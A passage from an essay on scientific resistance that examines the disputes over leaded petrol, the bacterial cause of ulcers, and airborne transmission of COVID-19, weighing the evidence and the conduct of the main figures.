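To support the first step, Kehoe needed people whom industry had not exposed to lead. He first used workers at the General Motors plant in Dayton who did not handle tetraethyl lead. He took the lead in their blood to be normal, but the plant was full of lead. When critics pointed this out, he went to a farming village in Mexico in 1930 and found lead there too, but the villagers cooked in lead-glazed pottery. Both comparison groups had been exposed to lead, so he could not tell how much an unexposed person would have in their body.

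Kehoe had noticed the pottery and published his measurements of it. He argued that old, seldom-scoured dishes released very little lead, and that soil on the villagers' food and fingers probably added more lead to their diet than the pottery did. This was reasonable, but only a guess. By 1965 he also accepted that modern people took in considerably more lead than primitive people had. He thought this did not matter as long as the body could cope, so his case now rested mainly on the balance and the threshold.

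The balance experiments had a flaw as well. Kehoe measured the lead in volunteers' food and in their excreta, and found the two about equal. But the volunteers were also breathing in lead. If they excreted only as much lead as they swallowed, the lead they absorbed through their lungs stayed in their bodies. The geochemist Clair Patterson made this criticism in *Lead Pollution*, a manuscript from the late 1960s. He estimated that people absorbed 30 to 40 micrograms of lead a day in total, about half of it from city air. They swallowed ten times that total each day, so an error of a few per cent in measuring food or excreta could hide the surplus. Ten micrograms a day, if the body kept all of it, would add up to about 110 milligrams in thirty years.

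The threshold depended partly on how Kehoe defined lead poisoning. He counted only illness that doctors could recognise in the clinic, and he found no such cases below 0.8 ppm. This left open whether smaller amounts did damage that doctors could not see.

### Patterson's measurements

Patterson came to the subject by accident, while determining the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of lead isotopes in a rock or meteorite can reveal its age. According to Tilton's *Clair Cameron Patterson*, Patterson first had to spend about five years learning to measure millionths of a gram of lead. At that scale, lead from the laboratory air and his chemicals swamped the lead in the samples, so he filtered the air, purified the reagents, and put his staff in gowns and masks.

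He then looked for the source of the contamination. He and a colleague found much more lead near the surface of the sea off southern California than deeper down, as one would expect if lead had recently begun to fall from the air. The isotopes indicated that the lead came from petrol. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow high on Mount Lassen had the same isotopic make-up, which differed from that of lead deposited on the ocean floor in prehistoric times.

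In 1965 Patterson published "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man" in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. He mainly argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. No uncontaminated people were available, so Patterson estimated the natural level indirectly. Plants and animals absorb calcium more readily than heavier metals, so the ratio of lead to calcium falls at each step in the food chain. From the behaviour of barium, a similar metal, he estimated that calcium is about 2,000 times as abundant as lead in soil but would be 500,000 times as abundant in an uncontaminated mammal. A human body contains about a kilogram of calcium, which implies about 2 milligrams of lead, whereas the average American had several hundred.

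Caltech's *Lead*, a summary that Patterson's university published in October 1965, gave his estimates of how much lead people absorbed each day:

| Source | Natural conditions (micrograms a day) | United States, 1965 (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Smoking (1½ packs) | – | 10 |

A non-smoker in a city therefore absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Average blood lead was 0.25 ppm, about a third of Kehoe's threshold. Patterson concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

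Patterson's figures were strong evidence of contamination, but he had much less evidence of harm. He reasoned that the human body had evolved with very little lead, that lead interferes with enzymes, and that the effects of a poison increase gradually with the dose. This made damage at 0.25 ppm plausible, but he had not examined anyone for it. A toxicologist could reasonably have accepted the geochemistry and still asked for evidence of injury.

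### How the field received him

The journal's editor sent the manuscript to Kehoe for review. Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication, so that Patterson could display his own faults. Needleman describes many angry letters from toxicologists, who resented a geologist's intrusion into medicine. Barber had listed this distrust of outsiders among the sources of resistance. Herbert Stokinger, a former chief of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's, also complained about the article, but said it had prompted a "large and necessary" programme of research.

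In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe denied that lead in city air had increased, citing measurements from Cincinnati that appeared to show a fall. But the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which could explain the fall, and Patterson pointed out that a national monitoring network had found an increase in Cincinnati. Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning. Kehoe said that few would be as certain as he was, but that he had more experience than anyone alive.

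Patterson objected above all to public health agencies working with the industry to decide whether its product was dangerous. The Public Health Service, the State of California and several manufacturers had jointly reported in 1965 that lead in city dwellers' blood posed no threat. Patterson recounts that he then persuaded California's governor to have the state's health department reconsider. In 1967 the department concluded from the same data that leaded petrol was raising the lead in people's blood.

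Patterson lost some of his funding during the dispute. He told Needleman in a 1992 letter that representatives of Ethyl had visited him and tried to "buy me out" with research money. After he refused, he said, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to get him fired. He wrote this more than twenty-five years after the events. The manuscript from the late 1960s supports part of his account, because in it he complained that the Petroleum Institute had cancelled its support. Neither document proves why the funders withdrew, though the Institute represented companies that sold leaded petrol.

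The evidence about official panels is firmer. When the National Academy of Sciences' research council began a study of airborne lead in 1970, it left Patterson off the committee. It also left off John Goldsmith of the California health department and Harry Schroeder of Dartmouth, who had both done important work on lead and were worried about it. A member of the Academy's staff told a reporter that Goldsmith and Schroeder might have disrupted the committee's work. Kehoe and scientists from DuPont and Ethyl became consultants, and a DuPont employee wrote the draft sections on lead additives and adult health. The report found no conclusive evidence that typical levels of lead in air raised the amount in people's blood. Patterson served on the Academy's next lead committee, which published his dissent as a separate chapter of its 1980 report.

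### Needleman's study of children's teeth

By then, researchers had direct evidence of harm. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist, wanted to know whether lead affected children who had never seemed ill. Lead in blood mainly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store lead as they grow, so he collected baby teeth from schoolchildren near Boston. *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children* (Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues, 1979) compared 58 children with high levels of lead in their dentine with 100 who had low levels. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, high meant 27 ppm or more and low meant less than 5.1 ppm.

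The high-lead children scored significantly lower on an IQ test, by about four points on average, and did worse on tests of attention and of processing speech. The researchers checked 39 other variables and reported that none explained the differences. Teachers also rated the two groups differently on nine of eleven kinds of classroom behaviour. But lead might have been a marker for some unmeasured disadvantage, and because the study compared two extremes, it could not show at what level harm begins.

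In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. They said he had excluded children and chosen control variables in ways that favoured his conclusion. Lead companies had hired both women as experts in a lawsuit in which Needleman was advising the government. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him of misconduct in 1992, as did the federal Office of Research Integrity in 1994. However, investigators found errors, including an inaccurate description of how he had selected the children.

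Some of the statistical criticism was sound, and it came before the charges. In 1983 a panel of experts advising the Environmental Protection Agency decided that the published analysis neither supported nor refuted Needleman's conclusion. One fault was that he had not adjusted properly for the children's ages. He reanalysed the data with age included, and the association with lead remained. Other researchers were also finding deficits. *Low-Level Lead Exposure In Childhood Influences Neuropsychological Performance* (1983) reported that, among 193 inner-city children, those with more lead in their teeth did worse on visual-motor tasks and verbal abstraction, though not on other verbal abilities.

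### The phase-out

The Environmental Protection Agency began to restrict lead in petrol in the 1970s, before Needleman's study appeared. It acted partly out of concern for health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers fitted widely from the 1975 model year to reduce other pollutants. The industry had long maintained that cars needed lead in their fuel. Patterson had replied that refiners could make better fuel without it if they invested in the equipment, and they now did so. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

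Nriagu estimates that Americans burned over six million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985. As leaded petrol was phased out, the average level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 in the 1990s, according to Needleman. Limits on lead in paint and food cans also contributed to the fall. Kehoe's threshold for poisoning was equivalent to about 80 micrograms per decilitre, so by his standard a child with the average level in 1978 was not in danger.

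## Bacteria and stomach ulcers

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or duodenum, the intestine just below the stomach. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stomach acid. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, then argued that a bacterium usually caused them. In 2005 they won the Nobel Prize in medicine for the discovery, as the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005) announced.

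When Marshall first proposed that bacteria caused ulcers, he had little evidence for it, and many specialists thought the idea was preposterous. Opinion shifted as controlled trials supplied more evidence. Popular accounts instead present Marshall as a modern Semmelweis, though one who was recognized in his lifetime. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth*, describes a medical elite that was wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise".

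### The case for acid

The surgeon Karl Schwarz coined the dictum "no acid, no ulcer" in 1910, and later treatments seemed to support it. From 1943 surgeons cut the vagus nerve, which stimulates the stomach to produce acid, and many ulcers healed. In the 1970s drug companies introduced cimetidine (Tagamet), which suppresses acid, and ranitidine (Zantac) followed. The physician Kimball Atwood reports in *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* (Science-Based Medicine) that reducing acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent on a placebo.

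The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. In hindsight, this suggests that the drugs were not treating the underlying cause. But the ulcers healed again when treatment resumed, as one would expect if acid caused them.

Doctors also believed that hardly any bacteria could survive in the stomach because it was so acidic. Researchers had seen bacteria there since the nineteenth century, but usually dismissed them as contamination or as a consequence of the ulcer. Early attempts to show that particular species caused ulcers had failed. Edward Rosenow, an American bacteriologist, thought that streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgery to remove the source. Other researchers could not reproduce his results.

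### The biopsies of 1954

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported finding no bacteria. He had used a standard stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Two researchers who found such bacteria in 1940 had stressed the need for a silver stain, and Palmer cited their paper.

Warren and Marshall later largely blamed Palmer's study for the neglect of bacteria over the next quarter of a century, and many historians and philosophers agreed. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked how much research on bacteria there had been before Palmer. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors.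 The string "acid" appeared in 145. The search left out work in other languages, and the database may have missed some relevant papers, but so few people seem to have been pursuing the bacterial theory that Palmer's study is unlikely to have caused its neglect.

The word "persecuted" fits John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, better than it fits Marshall. From 1958 Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 people. The Greek authorities refused to approve his medicine, and in 1968 a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He had asked the health minister for a trial in which state hospitals would treat 50 patients with his medicine and 50 conventionally, but nobody would run it.

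Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but points out how much his story resembles a quack's. Lykoudis relied on testimonials, did not record each patient's outcome, and never identified the bacterium he was supposedly killing. The authorities had good reason to withhold approval on that evidence. Their refusal to test the medicine is harder to defend, since the disease was common and a trial of 100 patients would have cost little.

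### What Warren and Marshall found

In 1979 Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a biopsy from a man with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He later found them in many other patients, and Marshall joined him in 1981. Between April and June 1982 they collected biopsies from 100 people already referred for endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible viewing tube into the stomach. Separate departments coded the microscope slides, the cultures and the patients' symptoms, and none saw the combined results until a statistician had all the data.

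The bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* grows slowly, and about thirty attempts to culture it failed, partly because technicians threw the plates away after 48 hours. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, busy laboratory staff left one plate in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 80 per cent of those with gastric ulcers, according to the *Medical Journal of Australia*'s *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. In January 1983 Marshall submitted an abstract to the Australian gastroenterologists' annual meeting, suggesting that the bacteria might cause ulcers. The philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that the society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions but rejected Marshall's.

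Despite this apparent snub, Marshall was soon able to publish elsewhere. *The Lancet* printed a letter from each man in June 1983 and their full study in 1984, despite unfavourable reports from its referees. The paper stated that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect. Bacteria might settle in tissue that an ulcer had already damaged, and most people who carry *H. pylori* never develop an ulcer. The evidence in 1984 justified testing the hypothesis, but not abandoning a treatment that worked.

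Microbiologists at a 1983 workshop in Brussels received Marshall more warmly than gastroenterologists did, and several began looking for the bacteria in their own patients. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) attributes the difference to the gastroenterologists' existing ideas about acid. This fits Barber's list of sources of resistance, but the two groups were also judging different claims. Microbiologists could confirm under a microscope that the bacteria existed, while gastroenterologists had to decide whether the bacteria caused a disease that already had a respectable explanation.

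### What Marshall's self-infection showed

A traditional way to prove that a microbe causes a disease is to satisfy *Koch's postulates*. Researchers must find the microbe consistently in diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease by giving the culture to a healthy animal. Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, he drank a culture of the bacteria in beef broth.

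Before Barry Marshall drank a culture of *H. pylori*, an endoscopy had found no disease in his stomach. About a week later he had vomiting and foul breath, and a biopsy then showed gastritis and large numbers of the bacteria. The experiment was good evidence that *H. pylori* can inflame a healthy stomach, which counted against the view that it only settles in damaged ones.

Marshall's experiment on himself did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers, because he never developed one. Although Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, writes that Marshall documented "the formation of his stomach ulcers", and the full title of Weintraub's article also attributes an ulcer to him, both are wrong. Thagard gives two accounts of how the illness ended. In one paper the gastritis cleared up on its own, and in the other an antibiotic relieved the symptoms. Either way, the illness ended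 too soon to show whether an ulcer would have followed.

### The trials

The better test was to remove the bacteria and see whether the ulcers came back. Between 1985 and 1987, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues in Perth treated 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers. They randomly assigned each patient to cimetidine or to bismuth, a metal compound that acts against the bacteria, and added either an antibiotic or a placebo. Bismuth with the antibiotic cleared the infection most often, in 20 of 27 patients.

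After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92 per cent of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61 per cent of those who still had them. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of the patients who were still infected and 21 per cent of those who were not.

These results, published in 1988, were not conclusive. The researchers compared patients by whether the infection had gone, not by their randomly assigned treatment, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Bismuth also darkens the stools, which would have let many patients work out what they were taking. In 1991 the American gastroenterologist Walter Peterson suggested that bismuth might heal ulcers in some way unrelated to bacteria.

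Later trials answered most of these objections. In 1992, David Graham's group in Houston reported on 47 patients whose ulcers had healed on ranitidine alone. All were still infected, and the ulcers returned in 95 per cent. In 1993, an Austrian group tested two antibiotics without bismuth. According to Thagard, ulcers recurred in 85 per cent of patients on ranitidine alone, but in very few of those who also took the antibiotics. This result made it hard to attribute the cure to bismuth.

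In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel of fourteen experts, none of them known as an advocate for either side. They heard from 22 researchers, including sceptics, over two days. The panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with *H. pylori*, and cited the fall in relapses as the strongest evidence that the bacteria played a part in the disease.

### How quickly specialists changed their minds

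The official consensus came about ten years after the *Lancet* paper, but only six years after the first controlled trial and one year after the Austrian trial. Thagard calls the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager" and reports that even gastroenterologists interested in the hypothesis disliked hearing Marshall push it at conferences before anyone had done careful experiments. Peterson told *Good Morning America* that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Marshall called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

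Some people were rude about the idea but still investigated it. One cancer researcher thought Marshall's claims were "totally crazy" and set out to disprove them, but he concluded that *H. pylori* was a major factor in both ulcers and stomach cancer. By 1989 researchers had published well over 100 papers on the subject. Marshall had come to believe that only a new generation of gastroenterologists would accept the theory. He was wrong, so the case is evidence against Planck's principle.

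Atwood gives different reasons for rejecting the story that doctors were dogmatic. He thinks researchers could hardly have identified the bacterium much earlier, because flexible endoscopes became widely available only in the late 1970s and methods for growing bacteria that are so hard to culture were also new. He adds that doctors accepted bacterial causes for Lyme disease and Legionnaires' disease in the same years, so they were not hostile to the idea of new bacterial infections. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because neither disease had an established theory and a profitable treatment for a bacterial explanation to displace.

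A few doubters were more sceptical than the evidence justified. In 1995 John Graham argued in *The Lancet* that medical authorities should not recommend eradicating *H. pylori* until someone had fulfilled Koch's postulates for ulcers. Thagard replies that doctors had long accepted that microbes cause typhoid fever and leprosy, although nobody had reproduced those diseases in animals in a form resembling the human illness either. Graham was setting a standard that medicine did not apply elsewhere, even though several trials had shown that antibiotics prevented relapses.

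Ordinary doctors were slower to change than researchers. In 1996 many still prescribed only acid-reducing drugs, and some patients learned of antibiotic treatment from newspapers and had to tell their doctors. The early antibiotic courses could require fifteen pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea, so a doctor might reasonably have hesitated to prescribe them. But patients who did not get antibiotics went on having ulcers that a short course would probably have cured.

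### Drug-company income

Tagamet and Zantac were among the most profitable drugs ever sold, and patients whose ulcers kept returning had to keep buying them. The campaign site GMWatch pointed out in *Nobel for stomach ulcer discovery raises questions* (2005) that a short course of antibiotics threatened to cost the manufacturers billions of dollars.

There is little sign that drug companies fought the claim that bacteria cause ulcers. Thagard writes that they "mounted no resistance", and Pfizer helped to pay for the Perth trial. He offers no further evidence, and he consulted Marshall, among others, who by 1996 was taking fees from many drug companies, including the maker of Zantac. Still, nobody seems to have found that the companies had anything like Ethyl's power to veto a government report on lead. The magazine Liberty Unbound notes that physicians, surgeons and researchers were all sceptical,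 and the acid theory was older than the drugs.

Money probably caused some delay in a less deliberate way. Clinical trials are expensive, and companies usually pay for them in the hope of selling a new drug. The antibiotics that cured ulcers were mostly old ones that any manufacturer could make, so no company stood to gain much by proving they worked. Researchers paid for many of the early experiments with funds meant for other projects, and government agencies in the United States and Canada were slow to see why the subject mattered. With better funding, researchers might have completed the decisive trials a few years sooner.

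### Zollman's model of early consensus

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to illustrate how a community can settle on the wrong theory even if every member reasons well. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), he studied a computer model in which scientists choose between two methods and share their results. In some conditions, the group was more likely to reach the truth, but took longer to do so, when its members knew less about one another's results.

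Suppose everyone knows that an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients. A new treatment cures either 60 per cent or 40 per cent, and nobody knows which. In fact it cures 60 per cent. Three scientists, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each start out 60 per cent confident that the new treatment is better. Each uses whichever treatment seems better, so all three try the new one on ten patients.

They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A cure is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is better than if it is worse, so each cure multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5. Each failure divides them by 1.5. The starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Ana happens to have bad luck:

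| Scientist | Patients cured | Confidence if everyone shares with everyone | Confidence if Ana and Cleo each share only with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Cleo | 5 of 10 | 40% | 77% |

If all three share their results with each other, they all see the same 14 cures and 16 failures. The odds fall to 1.5 ÷ 1.5², or about 0.67, which is a confidence of 40 per cent. All three go back to the old treatment. They can't learn anything about the new one from its results, so they never discover their mistake.

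If Ana and Cleo share their results only with Ben, Cleo does not hear about Ana's bad luck. She sees 11 cures and 9 failures, becomes more confident in the new treatment, and continues using it. If she cures six of her next ten patients, Ben's confidence returns to 60 per cent and he starts using it again. If Ben then gets a similar result, Ana also goes back to it.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit as limited communication. Scientists who begin with extreme beliefs keep testing their favoured method after a few bad results. But if they also communicate little, they may never agree.

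The benefit of sharing less is easily lost. If Ben had been the unlucky one, Ana and Cleo would both have heard about it, and all three would have given up. With 1,000 patients each instead of ten, misleading results would be so rare that it would hardly matter who talked to whom. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2017) notes that Zollman claimed the effect only for certain modelling conditions, and a real scientific community usually cannot tell whether it meets them.

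The model also fits the history of ulcers poorly. Zollman thought Palmer's study had been too influential and had ended a period in which scientists were pursuing both theories. If Radomski and colleagues are right, that period was already over. They doubt that historians can easily find another case that fits the model. They also point out that the scientists in such a model accept one another's results without question, whereas real scientists can criticise a method. Sharing Palmer's study widely should have made it more likely that someone would notice the unsuitable stain. Perhaps nobody did because so few people were still looking for bacteria.

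## Airborne spread of COVID-19

In early 2020 health authorities had to decide within weeks how a new virus, SARS-CoV-2, spread between people. By contrast, doctors who doubted that bacteria cause ulcers could wait for better trials, because acid-reducing drugs still healed their patients. On 28 March the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called the opposite view misinformation. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes how the WHO gave up this position in small steps over the next two years, with little publicity.

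### Droplets and aerosols

People give off wet particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk, sing or cough. Infection-control specialists, who work to stop diseases spreading in hospitals, traditionally sort these particles into two kinds. *Droplets* travel a short way before falling to the ground, and they infect people by landing in the eyes, nose or mouth. *Aerosols* float, and they infect people who inhale them. Aerosol scientists call any infection by inhalation airborne, while many infection-control specialists used the word only for infection over long distances.

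In still air, a small sphere falls at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter. For water, this gives roughly the following figures (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre):

| Diameter | Falling speed | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres | 0.8 millimetres a second | 33 minutes |
| 30 micrometres | 2.7 centimetres a second | 55 seconds |
| 100 micrometres | 25–30 centimetres a second | 5–6 seconds |

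Real particles also shrink as they dry, and draughts keep them airborne for longer. The WHO put the boundary at 5 micrometres, and its July 2020 briefing treated anything larger as a droplet that lands within a metre or two. The table shows that a 5-micrometre particle takes half an hour to reach the floor, so this cannot be right. The true boundary is nearer 100 micrometres, which is also about the largest size that people can inhale. A 100-micrometre particle is 20 times as wide as a 5-micrometre one and has 8,000 times the mass.

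It also had practical consequences, because distance, handwashing and a loose surgical mask protect well against spray, but people need ventilation and a *respirator* against aerosols. A respirator is a mask that seals to the face and filters the air (an N95 in the United States, an FFP2 or FFP3 in Europe). Jimenez and colleagues write that schools spent billions of dollars on plexiglass screens, which do little against aerosols and may make matters worse.

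### From "not airborne" to a new vocabulary

Barry Jones, a doctor, testified to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that the Environmental Modelling Group, which advised the British government's scientific committee, reported on 14 April 2020 that the virus was likely to spread by aerosol. He complained that this advice "was ignored". Jones was a party to the dispute, as he chaired the Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), a coalition of healthcare workers' organisations that campaigned for better masks.

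In July 2020 Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies air quality, and Donald Milton, an expert on respiratory viruses, published an appeal to the medical profession and public health bodies to recognise airborne spread. They called for better ventilation, air filtration and less crowding indoors, and 239 scientists backed the appeal. The WHO conceded that month that airborne spread was possible outside medical procedures, but considered it unlikely.

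The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) acknowledged airborne spread on its website in September 2020 and removed the statement three days later. In November the WHO began to promote ventilation, which does little to stop spray, without explaining why. On 30 April 2021 the WHO stated that aerosols were important, and the CDC said much the same a week later. The WHO still avoided the word "airborne". Around then, a senior WHO official told a journalist that the organisation was promoting ventilation because the virus could be airborne, but that it preferred not to use the term. In December 2021 the WHO stated on a page of its website that airborne transmission mattered at both short and long range.

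The WHO's April 2024 terminology report stopped dividing infectious particles by size. It calls them all "infectious respiratory particles" and uses "through the air" for any infection they cause by travelling through the air. This category includes both inhaling the particles ("airborne transmission") and having them land on the mouth, nose or eyes ("direct deposition"). The report left open which precautions hospitals should take.

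### The Skagit choir

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, rehearsed indoors for two and a half hours. One of them already had symptoms. County health investigators later found that 32 of the other 60 had confirmed COVID-19 and 20 more probably had it. Two singers died. The *attack rate*, the share of exposed people who fell ill, was 53 per cent counting only confirmed cases and 87 per cent including probable ones.

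One singer could hardly have sprayed droplets into the faces of 52 others. Suppose instead that the virus spread evenly through the air of the hall. If each person inhaled *n* infectious doses on average, and the doses arrived at random, the share infected would be

1 − e^(−n).

An attack rate of 87 per cent means that *n* was about 2. Doubling the fresh air would have roughly halved *n* and cut the attack rate to 63 per cent. Most of the choir would still have fallen ill, which suggests that the sick singer was giving off an unusually large amount of virus. Jimenez and colleagues point out that people vary enormously in how much they give off. Many infected people share a room with others and infect nobody, and doctors once cited cases like these to argue that measles could not be airborne.

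The choir outbreak is weaker evidence than it may seem. The singers shared snacks and stacked chairs, and the investigators thought that sitting close together had helped the virus spread. The outbreak also became famous because so many people fell ill, so it may not be typical. Infections in quarantine hotels are stronger evidence, since the virus passed between guests who were kept apart. Hospitals also reported infections among people wearing surgical masks and eye protection. But most of this evidence appeared months after the WHO had taken its position.

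### A century of distrust of the air

Jimenez and colleagues think the mistake began more than a hundred years earlier. Several of them, including Morawska, had argued for airborne spread during the pandemic. In 2021 Jimenez, the health researcher Trish Greenhalgh and others published ten reasons for believing that the virus was airborne. Jimenez and colleagues looked for studies that challenged the prevailing models when they wrote their history, but it is still partly an argument for their own side.

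For about two thousand years, most doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air. Then researchers found that cholera spreads through water, malaria through mosquitoes, and childbed fever largely on doctors' hands, as Semmelweis had argued. By the end of the nineteenth century, scientists had abandoned miasma for germ theory, though much of the public still feared bad air.

Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, wanted to end the fear of catching disease through the air. In *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910), he argued that most infections pass by touch or by spray at close range. He knew of evidence that germs could travel further. In 1905 the microbiologist M. H. Gordon had gargled with a culture of bacteria and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons, and some of the bacteria grew on plates more than 21 metres away. Chapin also realised that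 floating germs might explain infection at close range, but he thought spray was the better explanation because germs begin to die once they leave the body.

He also had a practical motive, which he stated openly. People who believed that the air carried disease saw no point in avoiding contact, so he could not teach them to do so. He found little evidence that common diseases were airborne and concluded that health officers could discard the idea "as a working hypothesis". This was a sensible guess in 1910 about where to put their effort, but his successors treated it as an established result.

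In the 1930s the Harvard engineer William Wells and his wife Mildred, a physician, began to test whether diseases spread through the air. William calculated that droplets smaller than about 100 micrometres dry out before they reach the ground and then float. The couple put ultraviolet lamps high in classrooms to disinfect the rising air, and far fewer children caught measles and chickenpox. Later trials in other schools gave mixed results, apparently because those children also shared air on school buses. Critics accused the Wellses of trying to bring back miasma theory.

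By 1962, William Wells and two colleagues had proved that one disease, tuberculosis, could spread through the air. For two years they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. A second group breathed the same air after it had passed under ultraviolet light, and none became infected.

This success may have produced the 5-micrometre error. Tuberculosis has to reach the deepest part of the lung to infect someone, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres get that far. Jimenez's co-author Katherine Randall and other researchers traced the error to the 1960s, when tuberculosis was the only disease doctors accepted as airborne. People apparently confused the particle size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air.

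An error of reasoning did more damage. Alexander Langmuir, who directed epidemiology at the CDC from 1949 to 1969, and several collaborators had studied disease in military barracks. They expected that spacing soldiers further apart would reduce infection by droplets but not airborne infection. Fewer soldiers fell ill, and the researchers counted this as evidence for droplets. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, much as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. The result was therefore what both theories predicted and did not favor either.

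For some seventy years, doctors took the easy spread of measles and chickenpox at close range as evidence that droplets carried them. They accepted in the 1980s that these diseases were airborne, after outbreaks in which people had caught them without being in the same room as the patient. In March 2020 the WHO again took easy infection at close range as evidence of droplets, this time for COVID-19.

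This history explains well why specialists began with droplets. It also shows that they held airborne spread to a higher standard of proof, since researchers needed two years and a colony of guinea pigs to establish airborne spread of tuberculosis, while nobody had directly demonstrated droplet spread of any disease. It explains less convincingly why agencies kept their position after aerosol scientists pointed out the errors. Jimenez and colleagues also liken their opponents to the doctors of Vienna, but they repeat the popular story that those doctors simply ignored or ridiculed Semmelweis.

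### Why infection-control specialists were cautious

A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) defends the early assumption that COVID-19 spread by droplets. It argues that because the virus was new, specialists reasoned from its closest relatives, SARS and MERS, which they understood to spread by direct and indirect contact and by respiratory routes. It adds that establishing how any virus spreads takes a long time.

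John Conly and several colleagues, including advisers to the WHO, argued in 2020 that they would expect an airborne virus to be far more contagious than COVID-19. Each person with the original strain infected two or three others on average, compared with a dozen or more for measles. They also worried that wearing respirators for long periods would harm staff. The argument about contagiousness fails because tuberculosis of the lungs spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. Harm to staff was a legitimate concern in deciding whether to wear respirators, but it isn't evidence about how the virus travels.

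During the SARS outbreak of 2003, some hospital staff appeared to have caught the disease while putting tubes into patients' airways. Specialists therefore reserved respirators mainly for such "aerosol-generating procedures". In a paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), advisers accepted that fitted respirators protect better against aerosols. But they thought the evidence that aerosols mattered much, compared with other routes, was "not sufficiently strong" to recommend respirators more widely. Jimenez and colleagues agree that the special rule for procedures was probably right at first. It became harder to justify when researchers measured the aerosols and found that breathing, talking and coughing produce more than many of the procedures do.

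The droplet rules did some good even though the theory behind them was wrong. Distancing reduces exposure to aerosols as well as to spray, so specialists who saw it work had some reason to think the theory was sound.

In March 2020, a careful specialist could have said that nobody yet knew how much COVID-19 spread through the air. The WHO's flat denial that it was airborne went beyond the evidence and is the clearest instance of resistance in this case. Some precautions against aerosols, such as opening windows and meeting outdoors, took almost no money or effort, so the consequences of being wrong favoured recommending them before anyone had proof. Delaying that advice is harder to defend than rationing respirators in a shortage.

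### Committees and standards of proof

A group of officials called the Infection Prevention and Control (IPC) Cell drew up the hospital guidance for all four UK nations. Jones told the Inquiry that it consisted of infection-control specialists, and that many other official bodies disagreed with it. The WHO made a similar choice in 2020 when it commissioned a team with no aerosol scientists to review airborne transmission. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the team considered only whether researchers had recovered live virus from the air. Nobody had recovered live measles virus or tuberculosis bacteria from the air, but doctors already accepted that both diseases were airborne. The WHO did not publish an equivalent review of the evidence for droplets.

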